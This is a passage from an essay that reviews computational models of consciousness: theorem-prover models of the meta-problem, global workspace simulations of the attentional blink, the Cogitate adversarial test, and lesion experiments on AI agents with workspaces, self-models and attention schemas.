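Suppose the program is given colors 20, 30 and 200. The theorem prover receives only the differences, which are 10, 170 and 180, so it can infer that the first color is more like the second than the third. When asked whether the first color was 20, it answers "I don't know," but it still concludes that each color has a definite value. This is a crude version of the human conviction that red has a particular quality that words can't capture.

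The same design leads the program to conclude that another agent might see inverted colors. If we replace each number *x* with 255 − *x*, the three colors become 235, 225 and 55, but the differences are still 10, 170 and 180, so an agent with these colors would give the same answers about similarity. People consider the same possibility when they wonder whether someone else's red might be their green.

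The program also judges that it can't be mistaken about its own experiences. Shlegeris based this on a theory by the philosopher François Kammerer. The program assumes that an illusion of something puts us in the same mental state as really perceiving it, except that the thing is absent. But being in the same mental state as someone who has an experience means having the experience, so an illusion of experience would be a contradiction. Sloman considers this sort of certainty trivial, because a voltmeter can be wrong about the voltage but not about its own reading.

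Chalmers thought that the program's reports resembled human ones in some respects and that researchers could build more sophisticated versions. But the program would fail the robot philosopher test, because Shlegeris chose its axioms to produce these judgments and it has no way to study philosophy and revise them. In an appendix, Shlegeris explains that the program's logic can't express a belief that someone holds by default but would give up after hearing an argument. The robot philosopher would need many beliefs like that.

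The program also fails to explain the contrast between experience and belief. If its numbers stood for dates instead of colors, it would have the same difficulty stating them, yet few people find dates mysterious.

Muehlhauser was disappointed with the project as a way of testing theories. He had guessed beforehand that programming a proposed mechanism would reveal something interesting about it in perhaps 20 percent of cases, for example that it was subtly incoherent. He lowered this estimate after trying a few, and found that much of the effort went into getting the theorem prover to work. He and Shlegeris decided not to continue, though he remained interested in seeing others make a more serious attempt.

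Chalmers draws a more general lesson that modelers can use without a theorem prover. If a mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it should be central to explaining why people say they are conscious. Global workspace theory begins to meet this requirement, because information probably has to be globally available before anyone can report it. But nothing about IDA's workspace would lead IDA to find its own states puzzling. Chalmers thinks integrated information theory does worse, because according to the theory, a computer simulation with no integrated information could make all the same reports as a conscious system. Causal density has a similar problem, since a high score doesn't explain why a system would say anything about experience.

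A critic could call the meta-problem a topic within cognitive science, like the question of why people believe in luck. Chalmers would largely agree, since he expects psychologists, neuroscientists, AI researchers and philosophers to work on it together. Ordinary models of memory and attention don't address the meta-problem, but it isn't specific to weak machine consciousness.

### Could building machines change the concept?

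Chrisley and colleagues suggest that the field might change what we mean by "consciousness" as well as answer questions about it. Many philosophers can conceive of a "zombie", a being physically or functionally identical to a person but without experience. If zombies are possible, a machine could reproduce every function of consciousness and we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything. Drawing on Sloman and Chrisley's 2003 paper, Chrisley and colleagues think that zombies may seem possible only because our concept of consciousness is still immature. People who design, build and interact with the right kinds of machine might come to see that nothing with such an architecture could lack awareness.

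This claim requires the concept of consciousness because it is about that concept. But it is a prediction about people, not a question that researchers can answer with a model, and it could be false.

An obvious test is to ask people about zombies. Chalmers cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 16 percent said zombies were inconceivable and another 36 percent said they were conceivable but not metaphysically possible. If Chrisley and colleagues are right, the share who find zombies inconceivable should grow among people who work with these machines. Such a change would be weak evidence by itself, though, because people might become fond of a robot and stop doubting that it has feelings.

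It would be more convincing if the change depended on how the machines work. Researchers could show people two robots that behave identically, one that monitors its own perception and one that looks up its answers in an enormous table. People with an improved concept should find it inconceivable that the first robot lacks experience but conceivable that the second does, and they should be able to explain why.

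The new concept should also settle cases that confuse us now. Sloman notes that most people think sleepwalkers are asleep and therefore unconscious. They also think that a sleepwalker who goes downstairs must see the stairs, and that anyone who sees something is conscious. These beliefs can't all be true. If people who had built such machines agreed on which belief to give up, and could justify their choice by describing what a sleepwalker's mind can and can't do, they would probably have learned something about consciousness.

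Researchers could also mistake a new definition for a discovery. If builders began to use "conscious" to mean "equipped with a global workspace", a zombie with a workspace would become impossible by definition. Researchers could check whether only the word's meaning had changed by asking, without using the word, whether there is something it is like to be the machine, and seeing whether the old doubts returned.

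Building machines could also have the opposite effect and make zombies easier to imagine, because people would see how little code it takes to produce talk about experience. Shlegeris's program expresses certainty about its own experiences, yet Chalmers expects most people to deny that such a simple system is conscious, and he warns against using talk about experience as a test for machine consciousness.

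## Have simulations of conscious perception predicted anything new?

Most of the models described so far reproduce something people already knew. A model that predicted something nobody had yet observed would answer the relabeling objection better. The best candidates are the neural simulations that Dehaene, the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues published in 1998, 2003 and 2005. They implement the global neuronal workspace, the neural version of Baars's theory. Gamez thought that this group wanted to model the neural correlates of consciousness and had little interest in building a conscious machine, so the simulations count as weak machine consciousness.

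### How the simulated network works

The 1998 simulation learned the Stroop task, in which people see a color word such as "blue" printed in green ink and have to name the ink. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes with the answer. In the network, specialist units for words and colors connect to units that produce the answer, and workspace units can strengthen or suppress the specialists. A vigilance signal, *V*, controls how active the workspace is. In *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, Changeux and Dehaene (2008) write that *V* falls by 10% after a correct answer and moves halfway to 1 after a mistake. If *V* is 0.2, one mistake raises it to 0.6, another raises it to 0.8, and a correct answer then lowers it to 0.72. Mistakes therefore make the workspace more active, and it goes through different patterns of activity until one suppresses the word. As the task becomes routine, the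 workspace becomes less active again.

That last result was not new. Michael Posner and Marc Raichle had already found in brain scans that frontal areas are very active when people start a task and much less active after practice. *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience* (Dehaene, 2026) lists them among the precursors of the theory. The 1998 model also does badly on the renaming test, because its workspace could fairly be called a "learning controller". *Apophatic science*, a paper on what such models can explain, describes that workspace as a place where vigilance and reward signals combine with the input.

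The 2003 and 2005 simulations don't perform a whole task, but they model neurons in much more detail. Each column of the network has 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, arranged in three cortical layers and a patch of thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The columns belong to four areas, A to D. Area A receives the stimulus and passes activity up to the others. Slower, more diffuse long-range connections carry activity back down from the higher areas. Columns that represent different stimuli inhibit one another.

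Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, first stimulated an isolated simulated column. Its neurons stopped responding almost as soon as the stimulus ended. In the connected network, a very brief stimulus sent a pulse of activity upward that soon died out. But if the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, the higher areas sent enough activity back to keep the lower areas firing, which in turn kept the higher areas firing. They call this sudden, self-sustaining activity "ignition". It lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds, until the neurons fatigued, and it suppressed the columns for the competing stimulus. Ignition never happened when they removed the downward connections.

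They then presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus, close to the critical duration, 100 times. The upward pulse appeared on most trials. The later activity was either strong or nearly absent, with few trials in between, because small fluctuations in the network determined whether it ignited. Dehaene and Changeux propose that ignition is how a stimulus enters conscious perception. If they are right, people should see a stimulus near the threshold clearly or not at all.

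### Testing the prediction

The 2003 simulation applied this idea to the attentional blink. People who look for two targets in a rapid series of items often miss the second if it appears within about 400 milliseconds of the first. Psychologists had known about the blink for more than a decade, so reproducing it was not a prediction. In the simulation, the first target ignites the network and inhibits everything else. The second still activates the lower areas but usually fails to ignite the network. The model therefore predicted that, during a blink, the second target would either look normal or disappear, rather than look faint.

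Claire Sergent and Dehaene tested this with streams of four-letter strings. The first target was OXXO or XOOX, and the second was a number word such as CINQ, French for "five". Participants identified the first target and rated how visible the second had been on a scale with many levels between "not seen" and the maximum. The targets were one to eight items apart. *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) shows that the ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale. Changing the gap mostly changed how often people saw the word, and had much less effect on how visible it was when they did.

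The group then recorded the brain's electrical activity while people did a similar task. The responses to seen and unseen words were the same at 96 and 180 milliseconds, diverged suddenly at about 270, and were very different by 436 and 576. The simulated trials followed the same sequence but diverged earlier, after about 110 milliseconds. The all-or-none pattern was the new part of the result. Edward Vogel and colleagues had already found in 1998 that a word missed during the blink still produces normal early responses, and even a normal response to its meaning, but not the late wave known as the P3.

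Sergent and colleagues (2021) found a way to test for ignition without ratings, which is useful because people could simply prefer the ends of a rating scale. Suppose a brain response ignites on a share *p* of trials, and its size is 10 when it ignites and 0 when it doesn't. Its variance is then 100 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 9 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. If the response instead grows smoothly with stimulus strength, its average could still be 5 at the threshold, but there would be no reason for its variance to peak there.

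Participants listened to a vowel hidden in noise at different levels. Variability peaked near the threshold about 400 milliseconds after the sound, and a statistical comparison favored the all-or-none model from about 300 milliseconds. When other participants only had to listen, the P3 disappeared but the peak in variability remained. So the P3 may have more to do with reporting a sound than with hearing it, while the all-or-none pattern appears even without a report. Dehaene (2026), in *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*, suggests using the all-or-none pattern to look for consciousness in patients who can't speak.

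Evidence in the same lecture weakens the prediction. Jean-Rémi King and colleagues showed people striped patterns so faint that they sometimes missed them, and used software to track the brain's response over time. Unseen patterns evoked nearly all the same stages of brain activity as seen ones, but more weakly and briefly. Dehaene concedes that the all-or-none separation is true "only in first approximation", and now describes ignition as the fast divergence of two paths.

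In 2025, Ulysse Klatzmann, Dehaene and others published a simulation that made a more surprising prediction. The simulation uses the actual connections between areas of the monkey cortex. According to Dehaene, it predicted that the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors, two types of receptor for the same chemical signal, would be higher in sensory areas than elsewhere, and measurements confirmed this. Probably no one could have worked this out without a simulation. But the prediction is about the anatomy of the cortex, and a model of working memory with similar dynamics might have made it too.

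### The same blink without consciousness

Other models explain the blink with little or no mention of consciousness. In 2007 Howard Bowman and Brad Wyble proposed that the brain can recognize many items at once but can register only one *occurrence* at a time. When a target appears, a burst of attention helps to register it. The model holds back further bursts until the target is registered, so that new items don't interfere. A second target that arrives in the meantime has to remain active without a burst, and often fades.

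Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2005) based their model on the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that releases noradrenaline. In the model, it responds to the first target with a burst of activity that makes the cortex more sensitive. It then goes quiet for a few hundred milliseconds, so a second target that appears during this period doesn't benefit from the increased sensitivity.

John Taylor's CODAM model (Corollary Discharge of Attention Movement) does make a claim about consciousness. When the brain sends a command to move the eyes, it keeps a copy that it can use to predict what the eyes will see next. Taylor proposed that the brain also keeps a copy of each command to move *attention*, and uses it to predict the input that attention is about to select. CODAM stores this prediction in a separate buffer. Taylor used the model to explain the attentional blink and why people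 respond faster to a target after a cue tells them where to attend. He then identified the buffer with the "pre-reflective self", the basic sense that an experience is one's own.

The reviewer of Taylor's chapter in Aleksander and colleagues doubted that he had justified this last step. It is unclear why predicting a perception correctly should make it feel like mine. If a car backfires behind me, I don't expect the noise, but I have no doubt that I heard it. The reviewer also thought that a sufficiently complex thermostat might implement CODAM. Both points seem to me right as objections to his account of the sense of ownership, but they don't affect his account of the blink. Renaming the buffer "attention predictor" would remove the claim about the self without changing the simulation of the blink. Taylor would have had a better case if he had derived a prediction from that claim, for example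 that people whose copy of the attention command is disrupted should see things normally but doubt that the experience is theirs.

| Model | Why people miss the second target | Role of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Dehaene and colleagues | The first target has ignited the workspace | Ignition is conscious access |
| Bowman and Wyble | The brain is still registering the first target | None needed |
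| Nieuwenhuis and colleagues | The noradrenaline boost is temporarily unavailable | None needed |
| Taylor's CODAM | Attention is still dealing with the first target | The copied attention signal gives a sense of ownership |

### Which data separate the models?

The all-or-none ratings do not clearly favor the workspace. In Bowman and Wyble's model, the brain either registers an occurrence or fails to, so one would also expect people to report the second target fully or not at all. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* gives a third explanation of Sergent's results, in which the frontal areas that set up a task are busy with the first target and only later turn to the second. The paper uses Sergent's experiment because researchers had already cited it to argue for a rival theory.

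The workspace simulation does not easily explain some details of the attentional blink. If the second target comes immediately after the first, people usually report both, though they often confuse the order. Bowman and Wyble's model can explain this because a single burst of attention covers both targets and the brain registers them together. In the workspace simulation, the targets inhibit each other, so it would need the added assumption that two neighboring targets can enter as one combined content. People can also report several targets in a row if no other item separates them, which is hard to explain if the first target fills the workspace. This is also a problem for Nieuwenhuis's model, since the later targets should fall in the quiet period. In 2009, Wyble, Bowman and colleagues revised their model so that attention stays available while targets keep arriving.

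Other evidence favors a role for consciousness. In *Consciousness at a Price*, Lamy (2017) separated seeing the first target from attending to its location, and found that seeing it was both necessary and sufficient to cause a blink, while attending to its location was neither. This rules out explanations that depend only on where attention has gone. Dehaene counts the blink's dependence on seeing as a prediction of the 2003 simulation. However, *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* reports converging evidence that the blink largely reflects limits of attentional capacity, which is compatible with Lamy's result if seeing a target uses that capacity. Bowman and Wyble could also account for the result by assuming that people register only the targets they see.

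The most distinctive prediction concerns tasks in which people judge a tone and then a letter that appears soon afterwards. People see the letter but respond to it late, because they are still busy with the tone. According to workspace theory, people do not become conscious of the letter until the workspace is free, so they should not notice the delay. Sébastien Marti, Dehaene and colleagues (2010) asked participants to estimate the timing of each event after every trial. As the gap between the tone and the letter shrank, participants took much longer to respond to the letter, but their estimates of how long they had taken stayed the same. They also thought the letter had appeared at about the time they finished with the tone, or later.

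Models of the blink make no prediction about this, and someone who only wanted to explain response times would have had little reason to ask. A critic could still explain it without appealing to consciousness, by assuming that judging time requires the same limited mechanism as judging the tone. More importantly, Dehaene's group did not need a simulation to make the prediction, because it follows from the verbal theory.

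### The Cogitate test

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), a group that included supporters of both global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, published a plan to test the two theories against each other. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* set out the predictions in advance. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

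The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI in one group, magnetic sensors outside the head in another and electrodes inside the skull in a third. According to workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should ignite when an image appears and again when it disappears, because the content of consciousness changes both times. The prefrontal cortex should also contain information about what the person sees. According to integrated information theory, areas at the back of the brain should stay synchronized for as long as the image is visible.

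The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when images appeared, but the researchers found no general ignition there when the images disappeared. The region contained information about the category of an image, but much less about other details, such as which way a face was turned. Integrated information theory did no better on its main prediction because the expected synchronization at the back of the brain did not last. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, points out that poor measurements can't easily explain the missing prefrontal response, since other areas responded clearly when the images disappeared and the same prefrontal sites had responded when they appeared.

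Supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. One possible defense is that people had no reason to notice exactly when an image disappeared, so the event never entered the workspace. That is plausible, but the theory's supporters agreed to the prediction before they saw the results. The defense would be more convincing if they tested it, for example by asking people to respond to the disappearance and checking whether the prefrontal cortex then ignites. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, extend the comparison of the two theories to monkeys and mice.

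### Distinct and wrong

A failed prediction counts against workspace theory, but it is also evidence against the claim that the theory is redundant. In the 1940s, supporters of the steady-state theory argued that the universe has always looked much the same. Astronomers later found that it used to look very different. This finding could show that steady-state theory was wrong only because the theory made a different claim from the Big Bang theory. Similarly, a theory of attention alone makes no prediction about whether the prefrontal cortex ignites when a face disappears.

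The Cogitate researchers declined to call either theory refuted. They followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists can reasonably protect the central idea of a research program by changing its secondary assumptions. He also thought that these changes must lead to new predictions that succeed, and that a program that only explains away its failures is degenerating. So a distinct program can make mistakes and still be worth pursuing for a while.

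This defense works better for the theory than for the simulations. The 2005 network has columns for two stimuli and nothing that represents a stimulus disappearing, so it did not produce the prediction that failed in the Cogitate test. The simulation's own main prediction, all-or-none access, has held up fairly well, but a model that makes no reference to consciousness can account for much of the same evidence. A critic could therefore accept that theories of consciousness are distinct and still doubt that finding their distinctive predictions required building a model.

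## Do AI agents built on theories of consciousness test those theories?

A modeler can remove one mechanism from a working system and leave everything else alone. Neuroscientists can't do this, and brain injuries rarely damage only one mechanism. Several researchers have therefore trained AI agents that contain a global workspace, a self-model or an attention schema, then disabled that component to see what the agents could no longer do. If a theory is right about what its mechanism is for, the agents should fail in the way it predicts. But they might fail in the same way even if nobody had linked the component to consciousness.

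### Four agents with parts missing

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) puts mechanisms from different theories into one family of agents. It criticizes many earlier projects for translating theories loosely, for example by calling a central variable a "global workspace" without showing that the system needed it.

All the agents move around a small grid, see the squares near them and choose among seven actions. The feedforward agent reacts only to what it currently sees. The recurrent agent also has an ordinary memory of 64 units. The workspace agent adds a workspace of four slots, a number chosen to match the three or four items that people can hold in visual working memory. The fourth agent has a workspace and a self-model. The self-model compresses the workspace's contents, the recurrent memory and the action the agent is about to take into a short summary, with no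 direct input from the grid. The agent's confidence ratings depend only on this summary.

The agents learned by imitating a hand-written program that knew the rules and solved thousands of episodes. Phua preferred this to learning by trial and error because it would make differences between the agents more likely to reflect their design. The self-model agent also learned to predict whether its own next answer would be right. Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random starting points for the main comparisons, but only five for some of the controls.

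In the first experiment, the agent saw a faint cue, decided which of two kinds it was, and on half of the trials could bet on its answer. Phua then replaced the self-model's summary with zeros. Accuracy barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.2 percent, but the type-2 AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance. Phua calls this a synthetic version of blindsight.

The agent's wiring made this result almost inevitable. The confidence output's only input is the self-model, so without the summary it gave nearly the same rating, about 0.54, every time. Accuracy also had to hold up, because Phua used a version of the agent whose actions come straight from the workspace.

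The controls are more informative. Confidence also fell to chance at predicting errors when Phua scrambled the summary, and the intact summary predicted errors better than a standard statistical compression of the same information. So the self-model had learned something about when the agent makes errors.

But if we applied the renaming test and called the self-model a "confidence module", the task, the lesion and the scores would all stay the same. The name "self-model" would matter more if the module represented the agent as seeing a particular cue, as Rosenthal's theory requires. The module learned to predict whether the next answer would be correct, and the agent has no way to report that it saw a cue or missed one. Taking the theory literally might suggest an experiment that the name "confidence module" would not, which is to alter the self-model rather than remove it, so that it represented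 a red cue while the workspace held a blue one. According to a higher-order theory, the agent should then report seeing red.

The lesion also differs from the one that causes blindsight, which damages vision rather than whatever produces confidence. The image network with a weakened first layer is a closer match to blindsight. Phua describes the result as a double dissociation, but that would require a second lesion that damaged accuracy and spared confidence. The only other lesion, removing the workspace, also reduced the type-2 AUROC to chance.

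### Cutting the only wire

The second experiment tested the workspace. The agent saw two cues, a color and an object type, then crossed an empty room and had to report both. It reported both correctly in 99.5 percent of episodes with four slots, 28.1 percent with two, and 0 percent with none. The feedforward and recurrent agents did about as well as guessing.

Again, the wiring explains most of this, because Phua sent the cues only through the workspace and the agents without one never received them. The experiment shows that the workspace agent used its workspace, which answers the complaint about loose labels. But it can't show that a workspace does better than an ordinary memory unless the recurrent agent also receives the cues.

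Phua also checked whether a simple classifier could read the cue from the agent's internal state during the delay. It could do so about equally well with one to four slots, but not with none. Phua loosely compares this jump to ignition but does not claim to have found a threshold. This caution is justified because ignition separates trials with the same faint stimulus, whereas this jump only separates agents with some workspace from agents with none.

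The workspace also lacks the competition that distinguishes Baars's theory from a blackboard. Each new item goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites the first slot if all four are full. In the plain workspace agent, only the module that chooses actions reads the slots, so their contents aren't broadcast widely and the workspace could fairly be called a four-slot memory.

### Results that the wiring did not settle

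The third experiment is the most interesting because its results could easily have been different. Phua added random noise to the slots and measured how much lowered accuracy to 75 percent. Noise at 4 percent of the size of the signal was enough for the workspace agent, and training that agent with noise didn't help. The agent with a self-model was still more than 80 percent accurate when the noise was half the size of the signal. Phua concludes that a workspace spreads noise along with information, and that higher-order mechanisms provide "quality control".

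One of the paper's controls counts against the second conclusion. When Phua switched off the self-model and let the actions come straight from the workspace, the agent was still robust, so the self-model was not filtering out the noise while the agent acted. Phua accepts this and attributes the robustness to the design and training of this kind of agent as a whole. Perhaps learning to predict its own errors taught the agent to store the cues more distinctly. A control with five copies fits this idea, since a compressor without that training was as fragile as the plain workspace. If this explanation is right, the benefit came from an added training goal, which an engineer could use without a theory of consciousness.

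Phua's last measurement was a version of a test in which doctors stimulate a patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. The response is complex in people who are awake and simpler under anesthesia or in deep sleep. The workspace agent's response was the least complex, scoring only 0.33, compared with 0.78 for the recurrent agent and 0.84 for the feedforward agent, probably because parts that depend on one shared state tend to respond alike. One might naively expect the opposite, since supporters of integrated information theory often cite the clinical test and a workspace ties the parts of an agent together.

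According to integrated information theory, a purely feedforward network has no integrated information, yet this one scored highest, so the measure was not tracking integration in these agents. Phua treats the result as a warning against transferring the test from brains to software, not as evidence against the theory.

That is reasonable, but it conflicts with Phua's argument for building such agents. Phua argues that if a mechanism doesn't have its predicted effects even in a simple artificial system, it is unlikely to be the right account of the biological one. Here a predicted effect failed to appear, and the failure was attributed to the measure. If successes count as support for a theory but failures lead only to changes in the agent or the measure, the agents are not testing the theory.

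Phua limits the paper to access consciousness and writes that the agents "are not conscious; they are reference implementations of theories."

### An agent that knows where it is looking

Attention schema theory makes a more specific claim, that a model of one's own attention helps to control it. In an earlier project, *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether such a model would help an artificial agent.

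The agent plays catch on a 10 × 10 grid. A ball falls from the top, changing direction at an unpredictable moment, and the agent has to move a paddle under it. Random noise covers the grid except inside a 3 × 3 "spotlight" that the agent can move. The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the spotlight is and contains nothing about the ball.

Wilterson and Graziano trained five copies of the agent for 150,000 games each. With the schema, the agents scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping the spotlight on the ball. They did much worse if the schema was switched off after training, and agents trained without it from the start scored only about 0.4. Even without the schema, the agent could have worked out where its spotlight was, since the spotlight is the only clear patch in a noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that the agent might have learned the task without the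 schema, given a larger network or more training.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop a schema by itself. They gave the agent a separate grid with a black square it could move freely. The agent learned to move the square in a way that hinted at the spotlight's position, and it scored as well as an agent with a built-in schema. When the researchers moved the square at random, the agent's tracking score fell from 3.74 to 0.93 out of 4. The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise, when it was hardest to see where the spotlight was.

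This is better evidence that controlling attention creates a need for something like a schema. But Piefke and colleagues had also removed the memory that the original agent used to store earlier frames. The agent could then carry information from one step to the next only through the spotlight, the paddle and the square, so the square may have served partly as memory.

The schema in the original game could just as well be called a "spotlight position display." Wilterson and Graziano point out that engineers already accept that a good controller needs a model of whatever it controls, and attention is one more thing to control. Their theory is distinctive in its account of why people say they are conscious. They answer "yes and no" to whether the agent is conscious, since it has a simple version of the information that, on their theory, leads people to say they are. But the agent makes no claims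 about itself, so the game can't test that account.

A later experiment tested another prediction, that a model of one's own attention helps with understanding others' attention. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify pictures of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some also learned to predict their own attention. A second network then had to judge whether a record of the first network's attention was genuine or scrambled, a task where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

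| | Judge has an attention schema | Judge has no attention schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged network has a schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Judged network has no schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network slightly better at judging other networks' attention, but it mostly made the network's own attention easier for others to judge. Farrell and colleagues showed that this was not a general benefit of extra complexity, because networks with a schema were no better at learning a second picture task. Pairs of networks with schemas were also better at coloring in a picture together without overlapping.

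The theory clearly led to these experiments, since an engineer building a picture classifier would have had no reason to run them. But the comparison doesn't isolate self-prediction, because the module that contained the schema also switched off some attention scores. This left a sparser pattern, in which scrambling may be easier to detect. A better control would be a network that switches scores off in the same way but never learns to predict its own attention.

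### Workspaces against ordinary baselines

More recent projects compare such agents with strong ordinary ones, which makes it easier to see how useful the added part is. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) trained agents to center a shape in a picture and turn it upright, given the picture and a list of attributes such as position and color. One agent combined these inputs in a "global workspace" of ten numbers and learned partly by "dreaming", or practicing in its own simulation of the task.

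This agent performed well after about 20,000 steps in the environment. The closest comparison agent, which was nearly identical but had no workspace, needed about 200,000. The two were similar in size, since the workspace added only about 55,000 parameters and the image-processing module alone had 5.8 million. When Maytié and colleagues removed either the image or the attributes, only the agents with a workspace could still do the task.

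The workspace had some advantages unrelated to the theory. It had learned how pictures and attributes correspond before the count of steps began. When one input disappeared, Maytié and colleagues set the workspace to rely entirely on the other, so the agent didn't have to discover which was missing. The agent also ended up performing slightly worse than a standard dreaming agent, and the experiment used a single simple task.

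Nothing competes for this workspace either. It normally gives the picture and the attributes equal weight, so it could accurately be called a shared code for two inputs. Maytié and colleagues based their training method partly on the idea of broadcasting, but they neither commit to nor reject the theory's assumptions about consciousness, and they say their results do not fully validate the theory.

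Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, go further in their wording. They added a module to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The module compresses the network's pattern of attention into a limited set of stored codes and reconstructs the pattern from them. They call the codes attention schemas, describe the method as "based on consciousness theory", and report better accuracy and faster learning. Renaming the module an "attention compressor" would not change the method or any of the reported benefits.

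### Is anything using the workspace?

All of these comparisons measure performance with and without a component. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, argue that this method can't show whether a workspace does what the theory requires. According to global workspace theory, specialist modules *use* the information that is broadcast. But one module could send a finished answer through the workspace for another to repeat. Removing the workspace would ruin performance whether the modules used the information or only repeated it.

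He and Wu built a language model to tell the two apart. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is, so the model has to combine the two to answer "Where is the football?" In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the model on the first story but replaced the first module's message with the one it produced for the second story.

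| What the second module does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Repeats an answer that it already contains | Kitchen |
| Learns from it that Bill has the football, then looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

The model gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when He and Wu left the message unchanged. In a variant with three receiving modules, all three correctly combined the same message with their own knowledge in 84 percent of cases. This resembles a global broadcast much more than a memory that only one module reads does.

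Other workspace models failed the test. In one, a single module could read all of the facts and learned to answer the questions alone. With the broadcast to the modules switched off, the model still got 2,017 of 2,048 answers right. Two other models, which differed only in their training data, were equally accurate, but one combined information while the other repeated finished answers. So a researcher can build a global workspace into a network and still not know whether the network uses it as one.

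Lesions can also understate how much a workspace does. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules. Removing the workspace reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, because the other route compensated. Yet replacing a message changed 76 and 134 answers as expected from combining information.

### What a lesion can show

A theory of consciousness usually makes one claim about what a mechanism does and another about which contents are conscious. Lesioning an agent can test the first claim and show that it is false. For example, the single-module design would be a counterexample to the claim that combining two facts always requires a global broadcast. He and Wu's results also changed little when the modules always had equal shares of the workspace instead of competing for it, so the broadcast's usefulness there didn't depend on competition, though it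 might in people.

Showing that a mechanism works as described doesn't favor a theory over rivals that predict the same result. Suppose that global workspace theory and an ordinary theory of working memory both give a 95 percent chance that an agent will forget its cues when it loses its only memory store. If the agent then forgets them, the odds between the theories don't change. Most of the lesions above show that a part is useful, and sometimes how, but a psychologist would have predicted the same failures without a theory of consciousness.

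The function also has to depend on awareness in people. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, reviewed experiments that compare how people use the same information with and without awareness of it. They looked for studies that accounted for the fact that people usually have less information about things they don't see. Awareness was most clearly linked to the control of attention. The evidence linking it to judging one's own performance was narrower, and people could still do some simple kinds of retrieval without awareness. The link with attention makes the game of catch more relevant than it first appears, but they also stress that such links constrain a theory of consciousness without explaining consciousness.

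A better experiment would start from a human deficit and damage the agent in the corresponding place. Researchers could train two vision agents of equal size, one with a workspace and the other with an ordinary memory. Both would learn to say whether they had seen something, rate their confidence and follow new instructions. The researchers would first replace messages, as He and Wu did, to check that the workspace was in use. They would then weaken the visual input from one side in both agents, to a level at which the two could still guess an arrow's direction equally well.

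If the workspace agent, without training on damaged vision, then showed the whole pattern of blindsight, including GY's inability to reverse his answers, and the other agent did not, the theory would have explained something its rival had not. If both agents showed the pattern, the workspace would be unnecessary. If the workspace agent could still reverse its answers, either the theory's account of blindsight or the agent would be wrong.

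The same agents could help distinguish two theories of consciousness. Researchers could leave the arrow in the workspace but stop the self-model from representing it. Global workspace theory predicts that the agent would still report seeing the arrow, while a higher-order theory predicts that it would deny seeing it. For this to be a fair test, the agent would have to learn for itself which parts its reports depend on. If the designer connected the reports to the self-model, as Phua connected the confidence ratings, the design would determine the result. Like the Cogitate researchers, the experimenters would also have to say beforehand which results they would count against the theory rather than attribute to the agent.

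## If a model copied every function of consciousness, would it still be only a model?

Suppose researchers built an agent that could do everything consciousness enables people to do. It could report what it saw, doubt its own answers, follow new instructions and puzzle over its own experiences. If damaged, it would fail in the ways people do. Whether this agent would be conscious or only a model depends on what consciousness is, and so, in part, does whether the relabeling objection succeeds.

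Torrance acknowledged that the line between weak and strong work is hard to draw for anyone who denies that functional and phenomenal consciousness are different. On that view, a model with all the functions would leave nothing out, so a complete weak model would be a strong one. Torrance added that the line can blur even for people who think functional and phenomenal consciousness are different. If functional consciousness is a genuine kind of consciousness, a machine that has it is conscious in at least one sense.

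A researcher could still build the complete agent and decline to claim that it was conscious. But if they think consciousness is a set of functions, their own view implies that the agent is conscious. On that view, the difference between weak and strong machine consciousness is how complete the model is.

### Nothing left over

Functionalists think that a mental state depends on what a system does, including how its internal states affect one another, not on what it is made of. Taking this approach, Sloman argues that researchers should collect all the known facts about what humans and other animals can do, including infants and people with brain damage. They should then show how one working model could have all these abilities, and devise tests to choose between rival models. Once they have explained every other fact about human minds, Sloman writes, "there will be nothing left to be explained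 about human consciousness."

The facts include abilities that may never show in behavior, such as thinking about numbers, so a machine that only imitated people's outward behavior would not be enough. But the argument depends heavily on the phrase "every other fact". Someone who believes in qualia will say that the feel of red is a fact missing from Sloman's list. Sloman could reply that the list does include people's conviction that red has a special feel, and that nobody can write the full list in advance. Physicists, for example, learned from their theories which electromagnetic phenomena there were to explain.

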